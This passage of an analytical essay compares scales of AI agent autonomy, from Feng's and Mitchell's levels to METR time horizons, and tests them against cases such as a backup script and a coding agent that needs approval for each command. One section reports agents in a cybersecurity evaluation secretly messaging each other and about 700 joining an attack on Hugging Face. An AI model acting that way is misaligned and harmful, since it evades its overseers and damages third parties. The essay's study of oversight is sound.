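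### The programmer and the overseer

A developer decides how an agent works before anyone uses it. Mitchell and colleagues define five levels that grade how much the model, rather than the programmer, determines which steps a program runs and in what order. The levels are easiest to see in a program that handles customers' emails.

At the lowest level, the program has the model summarise each email and prints the summary. Mitchell and colleagues call this a simple processor, because the model has no effect on what the program does next. In a router, the model decides whether an email is about billing, and the program follows one of two paths that the programmer wrote. In a tool call, the model chooses a function and its inputs, for example to look up a particular order. A multi-step agent also decides whether to continue, so it might look up the order, issue a refund, write to the customer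 and then stop. The "fully autonomous agent" at the highest level writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build this kind of agent. At every lower level, the developers control the code that the agent can access and can, for example, block it from communicating with third parties.

Mitchell and colleagues say that higher levels correspond to less input from the user and less code from the developers, but the two needn't change together. The email program could sort emails for months without anyone's input, although a programmer wrote every path it can take. The coding agent that needs approval for every command is at the top level because its model writes and runs new code, yet its user sees each command before it runs.

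Mitchell and colleagues list "system" as the only party in control at the top level, which doesn't fit that agent. They could reply that elsewhere in the paper they define a fully autonomous agent as one that runs its code "beyond predefined constraints", and that an approval prompt is such a constraint. That amendment would be reasonable, but the level would then depend on a user's settings as well as on who determined the program's flow.

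In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) assess "decision autonomy", the ability to implement decisions without human oversight, by reading an agent's code instead of running it. They score impact and oversight separately, using five attributes with three grades each. Impact covers what actions the agent can take, from conversation only to running arbitrary code, and how open its environment is. Oversight covers whether the agent's interactions follow a fixed course, whether it consults a human, and how well people can monitor it.

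Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. Eight could run arbitrary code, and seven never consulted the user. One of the ten, GPT-Academic, received the highest autonomy grade for its actions, its environment and its orchestration (how its agents interact), but the lowest for human consultation, because it always consults the user. It is much like the coding agent that needs approval, and a single overall score would have hidden the contrast between its grades.

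The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.65 for human consultation but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers add their own tools outside the framework. Ten applications of one framework are not enough to describe agents in general, but the results show that competent people reading the same code may disagree about what an agent can do.

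Even the human consultation grade can be unclear. AutoGen's setting for human input can be "always", "terminate" or "never". Under "always", the agent seeks input after every step, but if the developer has set an automatic reply, it may carry on after a delay. The human then has a chance to veto but doesn't have to approve, which would be a different level on the ten-level list. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. They suggest that the answer may depend on what kinds of action require approval, that is, on *z*.

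| Scale | Independent of whom | In what respect | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten levels of automation | The human who shares the task | Choosing, approving, being told | One decision |
| SAE's driving levels | The driver | Driving and fallback | While the feature is on |
| Feng and colleagues | The user, human or AI | Planning, approving, giving input | Not stated |
| Mitchell and colleagues | The programmer, and partly the user | Which steps run, and in what order | Not stated |
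| Cihon and colleagues, oversight only | The people who direct or monitor the system | Consultation, monitoring, fixed interactions | Partly: whether the interaction has a set end |

The table omits the impact grades because they involve no *y*. Access to the whole internet doesn't make an agent independent of anyone, though it lets the agent do more damage when nobody is checking.

The four test cases come out differently depending on the party. The script and the employee fit only by analogy.

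| Case | Feng and colleagues | Mitchell and colleagues | Cihon and colleagues, human consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Backup script that runs unattended | 5 | Bottom: no model affects the flow | Highest autonomy |
| B. Coding agent that needs approval for every command | 1 by approval, 3 by planning | Top, unless approval counts as a constraint | Lowest |
| C. The same agent with standing permission | 4 | Top | Middle or highest |
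| D. Employee whose supervisor approves each step | 1 by approval, 3 by planning | Top, with the same proviso as B | Lowest |

The script belongs at the top of a scale that measures independence from an operator, because it runs without its user, but at the bottom of one that measures self-governance, because its programmer determined everything it does.

### When the user is another agent

Feng and colleagues allow the user to be an AI system. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot passes it to an agent with specialised medical knowledge. The person is the chatbot's user, and the chatbot is the medical agent's user.

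If the medical agent does nothing without the chatbot's approval, it belongs at Level 1, even though it does not need any human's approval and no human sees any of its steps. A hospital that bought it as a Level 1 agent might well assume that a person was in charge.

The medical agent depends on the chatbot for approval, and the chatbot depends on a person for the question. Because these dependencies differ, it doesn't follow that the medical agent depends indirectly on the person, who may not have approved anything.

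Cihon and colleagues encountered this problem in some AutoGen systems, where one agent talks to a human while running many others that never do. In two of the ten applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, one subagent had a human in the loop, but the subagents that did the actual work did not. Someone who searches the code of such a system for a human will find one, and may overestimate how much that human oversees.

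Feng and colleagues define a user broadly so that developers can predict which agents will work well together. A system of only Level 1 agents would stall because each would wait for an operator, while a system of only Level 5 agents might communicate so little that it would be hard to steer or debug. Whether the user is human doesn't matter for this purpose, but anyone concerned with human oversight needs a second rating, with the nearest human as *y*.

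### An operator who never steps in

A programmer gives a coding agent standing permission to act and leaves it running. She could interrupt it at any time but never does. Is the agent independent of her?

If independence depends on what the programmer does, the agent is as independent as a backup script, but if it depends on what she is able to do, the agent is not independent at all with respect to being stopped. Both answers are defensible, but neither distinguishes between three programmers who would leave identical logs: one who reads every line and finds nothing to correct, one who has the window open behind another and isn't looking, and one who is asleep.

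Only the first programmer's power to interrupt makes much difference to what the agent does, because she would use it if something went wrong. Even her power depends on how quickly she can react. If the agent can delete a directory in one second and she needs five seconds to react, it is independent of her for that second. A power to intervene should count against an agent's independence only if its holder could notice the problem and act in time.

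A user's approval can also be a mere formality. Feng and colleagues worry about users who rubber-stamp whatever a Level 4 agent proposes. They conclude that a Level 4 agent that needs one simple approval to earn revenue poses similar risks to a Level 5 agent that earns it by itself.

Field data give some idea of how often a human is involved at all. For its February 2026 study, Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls sampled at random from its public API. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. About 80% came from agents with at least one kind of safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. The 73% figure doesn't measure how closely people were watching. Anthropic also can't see any human review that happens after the output leaves its API, so there may be more oversight than it counted.

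Anthropic concludes from the study that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", not approving every action. That seems right as an aim, but it is harder to establish whether people who give standing permission are in such a position. Anthropic found that experienced users interrupt more often, but these users still approve at least some actions by hand in many of their sessions, so the finding doesn't show how closely anyone watches an agent that runs with standing permission.

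The study also examined why Claude Code stops and why people stop it, using 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. The agent most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It stopped to ask for missing credentials or access in 12% of cases and for approval in 11%. In Castelfranchi's terms, the agent lacked a resource when it asked for a password, whereas it may have lacked only permission when it asked for approval. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% interrupted because the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much.

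Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) looks at decisions instead of interruptions. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, sorted them into planning (what to do and what counts as finished) and execution (which files to change and what code to write), and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

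No single level describes that division of labour very well, because Claude Code was largely independent of its users in deciding how to do the work but relied largely on them to decide what to do. The figures leave out non-interactive use, which Anthropic says is a substantial share of activity and presumably includes the sessions with the least human involvement. They also depend on a model to classify transcripts, though Anthropic checked its classifiers against automatic records and a stronger model.

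Claude took about five actions per prompt from users whom the classifier rated as novices at the task, and about twelve per prompt from experts. With the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family held constant, each step up the five-point expertise scale was still associated with about 9% more actions. Over four steps that compounds to roughly 40%, so other factors account for much of the raw gap. Still, the same product appears to work more independently for users who know the task well. If so, part of what a level describes depends on the user as well as the agent, and a developer can't fix it in advance.

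### Independence that nobody granted

An agent can also take independence that its operator did not give it. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposedly isolated from one another in a July cybersecurity evaluation, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

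If autonomy is defined by design, as Feng and colleagues define it, these agents were no more autonomous during the attack than before it, because nobody had redesigned them. But their behaviour had become independent of the evaluation's organisers, both in whom they communicated with and in what they attacked. For anyone affected by the attack, a definition based on behaviour is more useful.

As a partial answer, Feng and colleagues propose that a third party certify the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its tools and environment, after the developer has demonstrated that the agent behaves at that level "and no higher". An agent that acted more independently than its certificate allowed would breach it. The certified level is therefore a claim about behaviour that tests can refute, but only if they bring out the behaviour. Cihon and colleagues concede that reading code can't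 reveal behaviour that emerges only when an agent runs in a complex environment.

Recording granted and taken independence separately would help, because a single level can't show the difference between them. If the employee whose supervisor approves each step releases a piece of software without asking, she takes more independence than she was granted. An agent that has standing permission to act but keeps stopping to ask takes less than it was granted.

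Independence that an agent takes without being granted it isn't by itself evidence of self-governance. A lorry whose brakes fail on a hill has also escaped its driver's control. The fact that an agent broke its limits doesn't show whether it did so in pursuit of its own aim.

### Autonomy as the absence of retained authority

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper, judges autonomy by whether anyone holds a mandate over the agent, rather than by the operator's involvement. A mandate is a record of what the agent may do on behalf of a principal, who creates it by an act of authorisation and can revoke it. An agent with a mandate is called delegated. It is autonomous only when no mandate is in force, so that nobody "retains authority over its behavior".

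Ferreira separates retained authority from two things that people often confuse with it: the origin of the agent's goals and ownership of the agent. An autonomous agent may have generated its goals, had them from the start, or received them from someone who then gave up all authority over them. An owner's ability to shut an agent down does not by itself give the owner a mandate over it, because shutting it down ends its operation, whereas revoking a mandate ends its authority to act for the principal.

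Most systems that people call autonomous fail this test. A self-driving car is delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip, however well it drives on its own. Both versions of the coding agent are delegated, although moving from approvals to standing permission changes the agent's level on Feng and colleagues' scale. The employee is also delegated, by analogy. The backup script is a delegated system but not a delegated agent, because Ferreira requires an agent to do things like appraise what matters in a situation and revise its behaviour from feedback.

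In the four-place relation, Ferreira's *y* is everybody and his *z* is authority over behaviour. An agent is either autonomous in this sense or not, so this isn't a scale, but it handles the hard cases well. An operator who never intervenes still retains her authority. When one agent delegates to another, the authority it passes on may shrink along the chain but can't grow. An agent that exceeds its permission commits a violation but is still delegated. On this view, if the agents that attacked Hugging Face were acting under a mandate, they broke it but did not become autonomous. This is an attractive description of their status, since disobeying an order doesn't cancel the authority of the person who gave it, but it doesn't help predict what they would do next.

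The definition is less clear about an agent at Feng and colleagues' highest level. The user's request looks like a mandate, but once the agent is running she can't amend or withdraw it. She can only switch the agent off, and Ferreira doesn't count an off-switch as a mandate. She may still have authority if authority is a right, even though the agent won't respond to it, but if authority has to be effective, she gave it up when she started the agent. Ferreira seems to mean a right, since he describes the mandate as what the agent is entitled to do, but he also asks whether an owner "can override the trip", which is a question about power.

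His example of a game-playing agent that learns by playing against itself raises a similar doubt. He counts the agent as autonomous, but the laboratory that trains it usually sets its objective and can change that objective, which looks a lot like retained authority. He might answer that the agent has no principal because it doesn't play on anyone's behalf, but a laboratory that wants a strong chess program would probably say that the agent plays on the laboratory's behalf.

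Retained authority can also disappear without any change in the agent. A firm might close and leave a trading agent running on a prepaid server. When the last person with authority over the agent gives up that authority, the agent becomes autonomous, although it makes the same trades for the same reasons as the day before. This is sensible for assigning responsibility, because Ferreira makes the current owner answerable for an agent that has no principal. But only the agent's relations to people changed, so the agent can't have become any more self-governing.

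## Autonomy as capability

An agent can become more independent without changing, for instance when the last person with authority over it gives up that authority. It can also improve without becoming more independent. Suppose a company puts a stronger model into its coding agent and keeps every approval prompt. The programmer still has to approve each command, but more of the commands are right. Some scales count this improvement as a gain in autonomy, and so does one test whose own definition of autonomy should rule that out.

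### Levels of AGI

Researchers commonly use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean an AI system that is at least as capable as a human at most tasks. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), proposes a grid of levels in place of that single threshold. The latest version, dated 24 September 2025, renames Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional".

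The grid's rows rate a system's performance against that of adults who have the relevant skill, so its English essays are compared only with those of people who are literate and fluent in English. The columns separate narrow systems, which do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, from general ones, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new ones.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
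|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | Not applicable | A calculator program | A website where people do small tasks for pay |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the chess computer | None |
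| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

The ratings date from September 2023 and the 2025 edition keeps them, so they don't describe what current models can do. A general system gets the level it reaches on most tasks. The chatbots of 2023 wrote short essays at the Competent level but did most other tasks at the Emerging level, so they were rated "Emerging AGI". Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks count and what share of them a system must pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which audits several ways of defining AGI, gives the grid only partial credit for clarity because the step from percentiles to levels needs more detail.

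The grid does not take permission into account. One of the principles behind it is to focus on potential rather than deployment, so a system's level depends on demonstrating that it can do the tasks, even if the law or a cautious owner prevents its deployment. The coding agent is therefore in the same cell whether or not it needs approval.

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy in a separate table according to how a person and an AI system share the work. For each level, they also predict which cells of the grid make that way of sharing the work likely to succeed.

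| Autonomy level | How they share the work | Example | Likely to succeed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | The human does everything | Typing in a text editor | No AI |
| 1, Tool | The human controls the task, and AI automates mundane parts | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI |
| 2, Consultant | AI has a substantive role, but only when a human invokes it | Summarising documents | Expert narrow AI, or Emerging AGI |
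| 3, Collaborator | Human and AI are equals and coordinate goals and tasks | Training against a chess program | Expert narrow AI, or Competent AGI |
| 4, Expert | AI drives the interaction, and the human gives guidance or does subtasks | Advancing science with AI | Expert AGI |
| 5, Agent | AI is fully autonomous | A personal assistant that works alone | Exceptional AGI, or superintelligence |

Capability can "unlock new interaction paradigms", as Morris and colleagues put it, but does not determine them. Designers and users choose among the autonomy levels that a system is good enough for, and they may have reasons to choose a low one. A chess program that can beat every human can still be at Autonomy Level 3 when it serves as a training partner. Morris and colleagues expect that people will still want cars with no automation once Level 5 cars are common, for example for driving lessons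 and licence tests.

OpenAI's charter, by contrast, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so a system that always waited for instructions might not qualify, however capable it was. In the grid, a system that outperformed everyone at everything but responded only when prompted would be a superintelligence at Autonomy Level 2.

Although the word "unlock" suggests otherwise, an agent can reach a level before it has the matching capability. A programmer can switch off the approval prompts on a poor model, and the agent will then run alone and do the job badly. Morris and colleagues mean only that such an arrangement is unlikely to succeed, which is plausible, but their table has no proper place for an incompetent agent that nobody supervises. They add that Level 5 implies an agent that can act in an aligned fashion (roughly, as people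 intend) without continuous oversight and that knows when to consult humans. An agent that runs alone but never knows when to ask would therefore fall short of Level 5, even though nobody is involved in its work.

Most of the autonomy table still measures operator involvement. Capability appears as a forecast in the last column and is part of the definition only at the highest levels.

### Levels that join ability to oversight

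*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes an agent by four properties: autonomy, efficacy (how much it can affect its environment), the complexity of its goals, and generality. The paper's autonomy levels adapt SAE's driving levels to agents of all kinds. Most of the levels describe both what the system can do and the involvement of its principal, the person or group it acts for.

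| Level | What the system can do | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0, no autonomy | Act only in the manner the principal dictates | Dictates, and supplies the system's ability to act |
| A.1, restricted | Conduct a single automated task | Directly oversees every other task |
| A.2, partial | Conduct a range of automated tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control at any time |
| A.3, intermediate | Perform the majority of tasks independently | Gives input on critical decisions |
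| A.4, high | Perform all tasks in certain circumstances | Oversees when those circumstances don't hold |
| A.5, full | Perform all tasks | Nothing: there is no "oversight or control" |

Ability increases down the middle column while involvement decreases down the right-hand column, so no row describes a highly capable agent that is closely supervised.

The coding agent that needs approval for every command is such an agent. It can do most, perhaps nearly all, programming tasks, so the middle column puts it at A.3 or A.4. But at A.3 the principal gives input only on critical decisions, while this agent's programmer also rules on trivial ones. At A.2 she would stand ready to take over, which is still less involvement than approving every command. At A.1 one task would run without her direct oversight, but none of this agent's tasks do. A.0 doesn't fit either, because there the principal dictates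 how the system acts, whereas this agent picks each command and the programmer only approves or rejects it.

The word "can" causes much of this trouble. "A junior doctor can prescribe opioids" may mean that she knows how to, or that the hospital lets her. If "can" means ability at every level of the scale, the approval prompts don't affect the coding agent's level. If it means permission, the agent is near the bottom, and giving it a stronger model doesn't change that.

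Kasirzadeh and Gabriel seem to need autonomy to mean both being able to work without control and actually doing so. They define an A.5 system as one that "is able to perform all tasks without oversight or control", and they consider full autonomy undesirable, outside special cases, because "it entails the loss of the principal's control". But a system that is able to work without control may still be controlled, just as a teenager who is able to live alone may still live under her parents' rules. The principal loses control only if A.5 means that the system actually works without it.

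That reading creates a problem for Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's proposal to match the strength of oversight to the level of autonomy. Under the proposal, periodic review may be enough at A.1, while an A.4 agent may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. Suppose a regulator orders this for an A.4 agent. The agent now has a principal who is engaged and ready to take control at any time, which is the description of A.2, so it qualifies for lighter oversight. Once the regulator lightens the oversight, the agent is back at A.4. The scale avoids this loop only if the level describes what the agent could do without oversight.

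The best defence is that they rate a system as deployed, and they do stress that an agent's profile can change with its deployment. The coding agent would then get a low level if its user must approve its actions and a high level if not, which would make the scale a coherent measure of independence. But their own ratings don't quite follow this approach. They put Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at A.3 because it can carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision, and don't consider whether its user lets it.

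AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, is also at A.3. It does a single task, which sounds like A.1, but the paper rates it higher because it plays without human oversight. It seems to fall short of A.4 because people start and end the games and deal with technical faults. "Tasks" here evidently means the steps of one job. It is less clear whether the paper counts steps or kinds of job when it rates ChatGPT-3.5 or a Waymo taxi. The choice matters for the backup script, which is at A.1 if we count kinds of job, because it only copies files, but at A.5 if we count steps, because it performs all of them with nobody there. Counting kinds of job would also duplicate the paper's separate scale for generality.

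### Berlin's positive freedom

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel connect autonomy to the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative and positive freedom. They define negative freedom as freedom from certain external constraints and positive freedom as "the capacity to pursue goals without assistance". The first definition is close enough to Berlin's, which was the absence of interference by other people, but the second differs from what he meant by positive freedom.

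In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin traced positive freedom to a person's wish to be her own master. This depends on who or what determines her actions, not on how much she can do without help. A forger who needs no assistance but works for a gang out of fear has the capacity that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe, but he isn't his own master. A paralysed writer who dictates her books to an assistant can't produce a page alone, but she is her own master because she decides everything that goes on it. Berlin also didn't count inability, such as being unable to jump ten feet into the air, as a lack of political liberty.

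Berlin distrusted positive freedom because rulers could claim to know what people's "real" selves wanted and coerce them in the name of those selves. This worry makes sense if positive freedom is about which self is in charge, but would be odd if it were about the capacity to work without help.

The scale doesn't depend on this one-sentence gloss, but the gloss may lead readers to think that A.0 to A.5 cover both kinds of freedom, when they cover independence and capability. The framework comes closest to Berlin's idea at the top of its separate scale for goal complexity, where an agent can "generate its own goal structures in an unbounded way". An agent could reach that level and still need its principal's approval for every step.

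### Assisted evaluation

Feng and colleagues define autonomy by an agent's design rather than its capability. They also propose a way to determine an agent's level, because an outside body that certifies agents can't rely on the developer's claim alone.

In an *assisted evaluation*, the tester picks a benchmark and a success threshold *T*. The agent first attempts the tasks with no user. If it reaches *T*, it is at Level 5. If not, a standby user joins in as a Level 4 user would, for example by approving and rejecting proposals. If the agent still falls short, the user gives the advice and preferences of a Level 3 user, and so on down to Level 1. The user logs these actions, and the tester assigns a level by comparing the log with the descriptions of the levels. An agent at Level 1 needs all five rounds, so the tester may start at the expected level to save money.

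The procedure looks for "the minimum level of user involvement needed" to pass. That quantity depends on how good the model is.

Suppose a developer builds a coding agent and instructs it to turn to the user only when it is stuck, which is Level 4 behaviour. The interface also lets the user advise the agent or take over. A year later the developer swaps in a better model and changes nothing else. The table gives invented success rates for both versions.

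| What the user does | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Level 5) | 45% | 72% |
| Approves and rejects (Level 4) | 58% | 84% |
| Advises (Level 3) | 70% | 90% |
| Shares the work (Level 2) | 83% | 94% |
| Leads the work (Level 1) | 91% | 96% |

With *T* at 80%, the older version needs the user to share the work in order to pass, so it is at Level 2. The newer version needs only the user's approvals, so it is at Level 4. It has gained two levels with the same instructions, tools and interface.

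The levels also depend on the tester's choice of *T*. At 90%, the two versions drop to Levels 1 and 3. At 70%, they rise to Levels 3 and 5, which puts the newer version above the level it was built for. The newer version still stops when it is stuck and fails those tasks because no user is there, but it passes enough of the others to reach Level 5. Harder tasks would also lower the levels, and easier ones would raise them.

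The evaluation conflicts with the definition. Feng and colleagues' central claim is that autonomy is separate from capability. In the example only the success rates changed, so the definition gives both versions the same level, but the evaluation gives them different ones. One could argue that the model is part of the design, so a new model is a new design. Feng and colleagues do count constraints on the model among the means by which a developer sets an agent's autonomy, and training a model to ask more questions would be one such constraint, but no constraint of this kind changed in the example.

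A more promising defence is that the evaluation is perhaps supposed to find the highest level at which an agent would do its job acceptably. This would fit the rule that a developer who changes an agent's model has to renew its certificate, and the result is worth knowing before deployment. But the certificate is also supposed to show that the agent will behave at the stated level "and no higher". The evaluation can't show this, because an agent may get a low level just for being bad at its job. The older version, for example, gets a Level 2 certificate because it fails more than half its tasks when left alone. It will still run without advice if someone lets it, delete the wrong file, and carry on.

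The conflict arises because Feng and colleagues describe what they want to measure in two different ways. They write that an evaluation should record the involvement "requested by an agent", but a few lines later they ask for the involvement the agent *needs*. These can differ, since an overconfident agent may need a lot of help and request none, while a timid one may keep asking about things it could have settled itself.

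The best fix is probably to measure the level and the success rate separately. To find the level, the tester would run the agent with a standby user who does only what the agent's design calls for, answering when it asks and approving when it waits. The tester could then identify the user's role from the log whether or not the agent succeeds. Both versions in the example would be at Level 4. The tester would separately report their success rates with the user in that role, 58% for the older version and 84% for the newer one. A developer who requires 80% could release the newer version at Level 4 but would have to hold back or redesign the older one. The threshold would then be a condition for deployment instead of part of the definition of "autonomy".

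Feng and colleagues define Level 4 by the circumstances in which an agent turns to its user, not by how often it does so. An agent that asks only when it is stuck is at Level 4 whether it gets stuck twice a day or twice a year. A better model gets stuck less often, so its log shows fewer requests, but this does not change the agent's level.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) already makes a similar distinction, with one set of levels for the degree of supervision and another for "levels of autonomy in terms of capability". It uses the word "autonomy" only for capability, whereas Feng and colleagues define it by the user's involvement, so even people who separate the two properties disagree about which one to call autonomy.

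### What a model can do when nobody helps

Developers often use "autonomous" to describe what a model can do in a test that gives it no help. A driving test is similar. The examiner doesn't help because she wants to know what the learner can do, and a learner who passes may still never drive without a parent in the car.

Developers' safety frameworks set out in advance which abilities would make a model risky enough to need stronger safeguards. Feng and colleagues observe that Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks (they cite editions from October 2024 and February 2025) both set thresholds based on a model's ability to complete certain multi-step tasks autonomously, such as doing AI research or earning money for itself. A model that succeeds at such a task in testing crosses the threshold, even if every product that contains it requires approval at every step.

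It makes sense to leave permission out of a threshold and test what the model would do without approval prompts, because the prompts are easy to remove and a developer can't know in advance who will remove them. But an all-or-nothing test with an 80% threshold would miss the newer model in the invented table, which reaches 72% without help and 84% with a few approvals. Developers could avoid this by also testing with small amounts of help.

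The best-known measurement of this kind is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then had models attempt them. Each model attempted each task around eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR then used a fitted logistic curve to predict each model's chance of success from the logarithm of the time humans took.

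If *t* is the human's time in minutes, the curve has the form

log-odds of success = *a* − *b* × log₂(*t*)

where *a* and *b* are numbers that the fitting procedure chooses for each model. The log-odds are zero when success and failure are equally likely, so the horizon is the *t* at which log₂(*t*) = *a*/*b*. Take an invented model with *a* = 6 and *b* = 0.75. Its 50% horizon is 2⁸ = 256 minutes, a little over four hours. A user who wants it to succeed 80% of the time needs log-odds of about 1.39, and the horizon shrinks to about 71 minutes. A horizon of four hours therefore doesn't mean that anyone can leave the model with four-hour jobs and expect them to get done.

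METR's measurement complements assisted evaluation. METR gives no help and varies task length, while Feng and colleagues keep the tasks fixed and vary the help. Both results rise when the model improves. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention time horizons as a possible measure of goal complexity, not autonomy.

The 2025 paper put the horizon of frontier models such as OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. METR (2026) revised its task collection in January and estimated horizons of 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In the January data, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

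METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the Mythos figure is only a lower bound. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend.

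The original tasks also came only from software engineering and research. Because AI abilities differ greatly between kinds of task, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covered other areas, including self-driving and computer use, but the data for many of them were weaker. A long time horizon in software is weak evidence of how long a model could run a warehouse.

### The same three cases on every scale

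In September 2026, Lassiter and Bent published a compendium of tests and metrics for agents from across the field, with a public online resource. They present four autonomy scales side by side and sort three by what the levels describe: the agent's performance of tasks (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel), the agent's role (Morris and colleagues), and the user's role (Feng and colleagues). The fourth, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, also centres on the user. At its lowest level, the system only makes recommendations. At the next level up, a low-autonomy system acts if a human approves. A medium-autonomy system acts unless a human stops it, and a high-autonomy system acts without any human involvement.

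Lassiter and Bent conclude that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, and give Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels as an example. The example isn't ideal, since those levels have no accompanying benchmark, but half of each level's description reads like a benchmark result.

The compendium also includes a score for "volition", which runs from a system that acts only when prompted to one that "sustains endogenous, self-directed agency". Lassiter and Bent list it under goal-directed behaviour. Like Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, they include something close to self-governance but place it outside the section called autonomy.

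The table rates three of the test cases on each scale. For the assisted evaluation, the tasks are programming tasks, *T* is 80%, and the coding agent runs on the newer model from the invented example.

| Scale | A. Backup script | B. Coding agent, approval for every command | C. Same agent, standing permission | What decides the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten levels of automation | 8 | 5 | 7 | Who approves the action and who hears of it |
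| SAE's driving levels, by analogy | 0 or 4 | 2 | 3 or 4 | The role its makers intended |
| Feng and colleagues, by definition | 5 | 1 or 3 | 4 | The user's role |
| Cihon and colleagues, human consultation | Highest | Lowest | Middle or highest | Whether the agent consults a human |
| OECD | High | Low | Medium | Whether a human approves or can step in |
| Morris and colleagues, autonomy | 0 | 2 or 4 | 4 or 5 | How a human and an AI share the work |
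| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | 1 or 5 | Near 0, or 3 to 4 | 3 to 4 | Ability and oversight together |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Bottom | Top, unless approval counts as a constraint | Top | Whether the model or the programmer determines the steps |
| Assisted evaluation | None | 1 or 4 | 4 | The least help with which it passes |
| Morris and colleagues, performance | 0, narrow | 2 or higher | Same as B | Skill compared with skilled adults |
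| METR's time horizon | None | Same as C | Same as B | Length of task it completes half the time, without help |

The script's rating varies the most from scale to scale. It is at or near the top of the scales that measure only what a human does while the job runs. The performance grid and the time horizon put it at the bottom or leave it out, since it can't write code. On an assisted evaluation it fails every programming task however much the user helps, but if the tester used backups as the benchmark, it would pass without help and reach Level 5. Mitchell and colleagues also rate it lowest, but because a programmer fixed all its steps. A highly capable program would get the same rating on their scale if its steps were all fixed that way.

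The script is at Level 0 on Morris and colleagues' autonomy table because it contains no AI. They describe that level as "human does everything", which is an odd description of a script that runs while the human is asleep. The table therefore can't show that some very simple software needs no human involvement.

B and C get different ratings on every scale that includes approval as a criterion. They get the same rating on the performance grid and the time horizon, which measure only what the agent can do. METR in effect always tests C, because nobody approves the commands during its tests. Mitchell and colleagues' scale also rates B and C equally, unless an approval prompt counts as a constraint.

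Several cells contain two ratings because the scale combines properties that put the agent at different levels, as approval and planning do when Feng and colleagues' definition is applied to B. Morris and colleagues list a code-generating model that speeds up programming as an example of Level 2, but B also drives the interaction, which is Level 4. C reaches their Level 5 only if it asks when it should. In the assisted evaluation, B stalls in the first round because nobody approves its first command. It passes in the round that supplies approvals, which suggests Level 4, but the log will show that a user approved every command, which is closer to Level 1.

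The scales disagree least about C, since nearly every scale that assigns it a level puts it in the upper half. C is both capable and unsupervised, like most of the agents that companies demonstrate. Someone who thinks mainly of such agents will rarely notice whether a scale measures capability or lack of supervision.

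## Personal autonomy and the levels

Accounts of personal autonomy are mostly about a person's reasons for acting. A coding agent can move up an autonomy scale without any change in its reasons, if it has any. It moves up most scales when the programmer using it lets it run commands without approval, and up the others when it gets a better model.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes a problem shared by accounts of autonomy. Everything people do is a response to circumstances they can't control, yet only some influences stop them from governing themselves. Philosophers agree that brainwashing and addiction do this, but disagree about why. Depending on the account, the reason is how a person's motives fit with her other attitudes, how she acquired those motives, or how much power other people have over her.

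### What makes a motive a person's own

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 answer relies on desires about desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. Frankfurt imagines a therapist who wants to feel her patients' craving so that she can understand them better, but doesn't want the craving to lead her to take the drug. If she did, she would have what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, which is a desire for a particular desire to move her to act.

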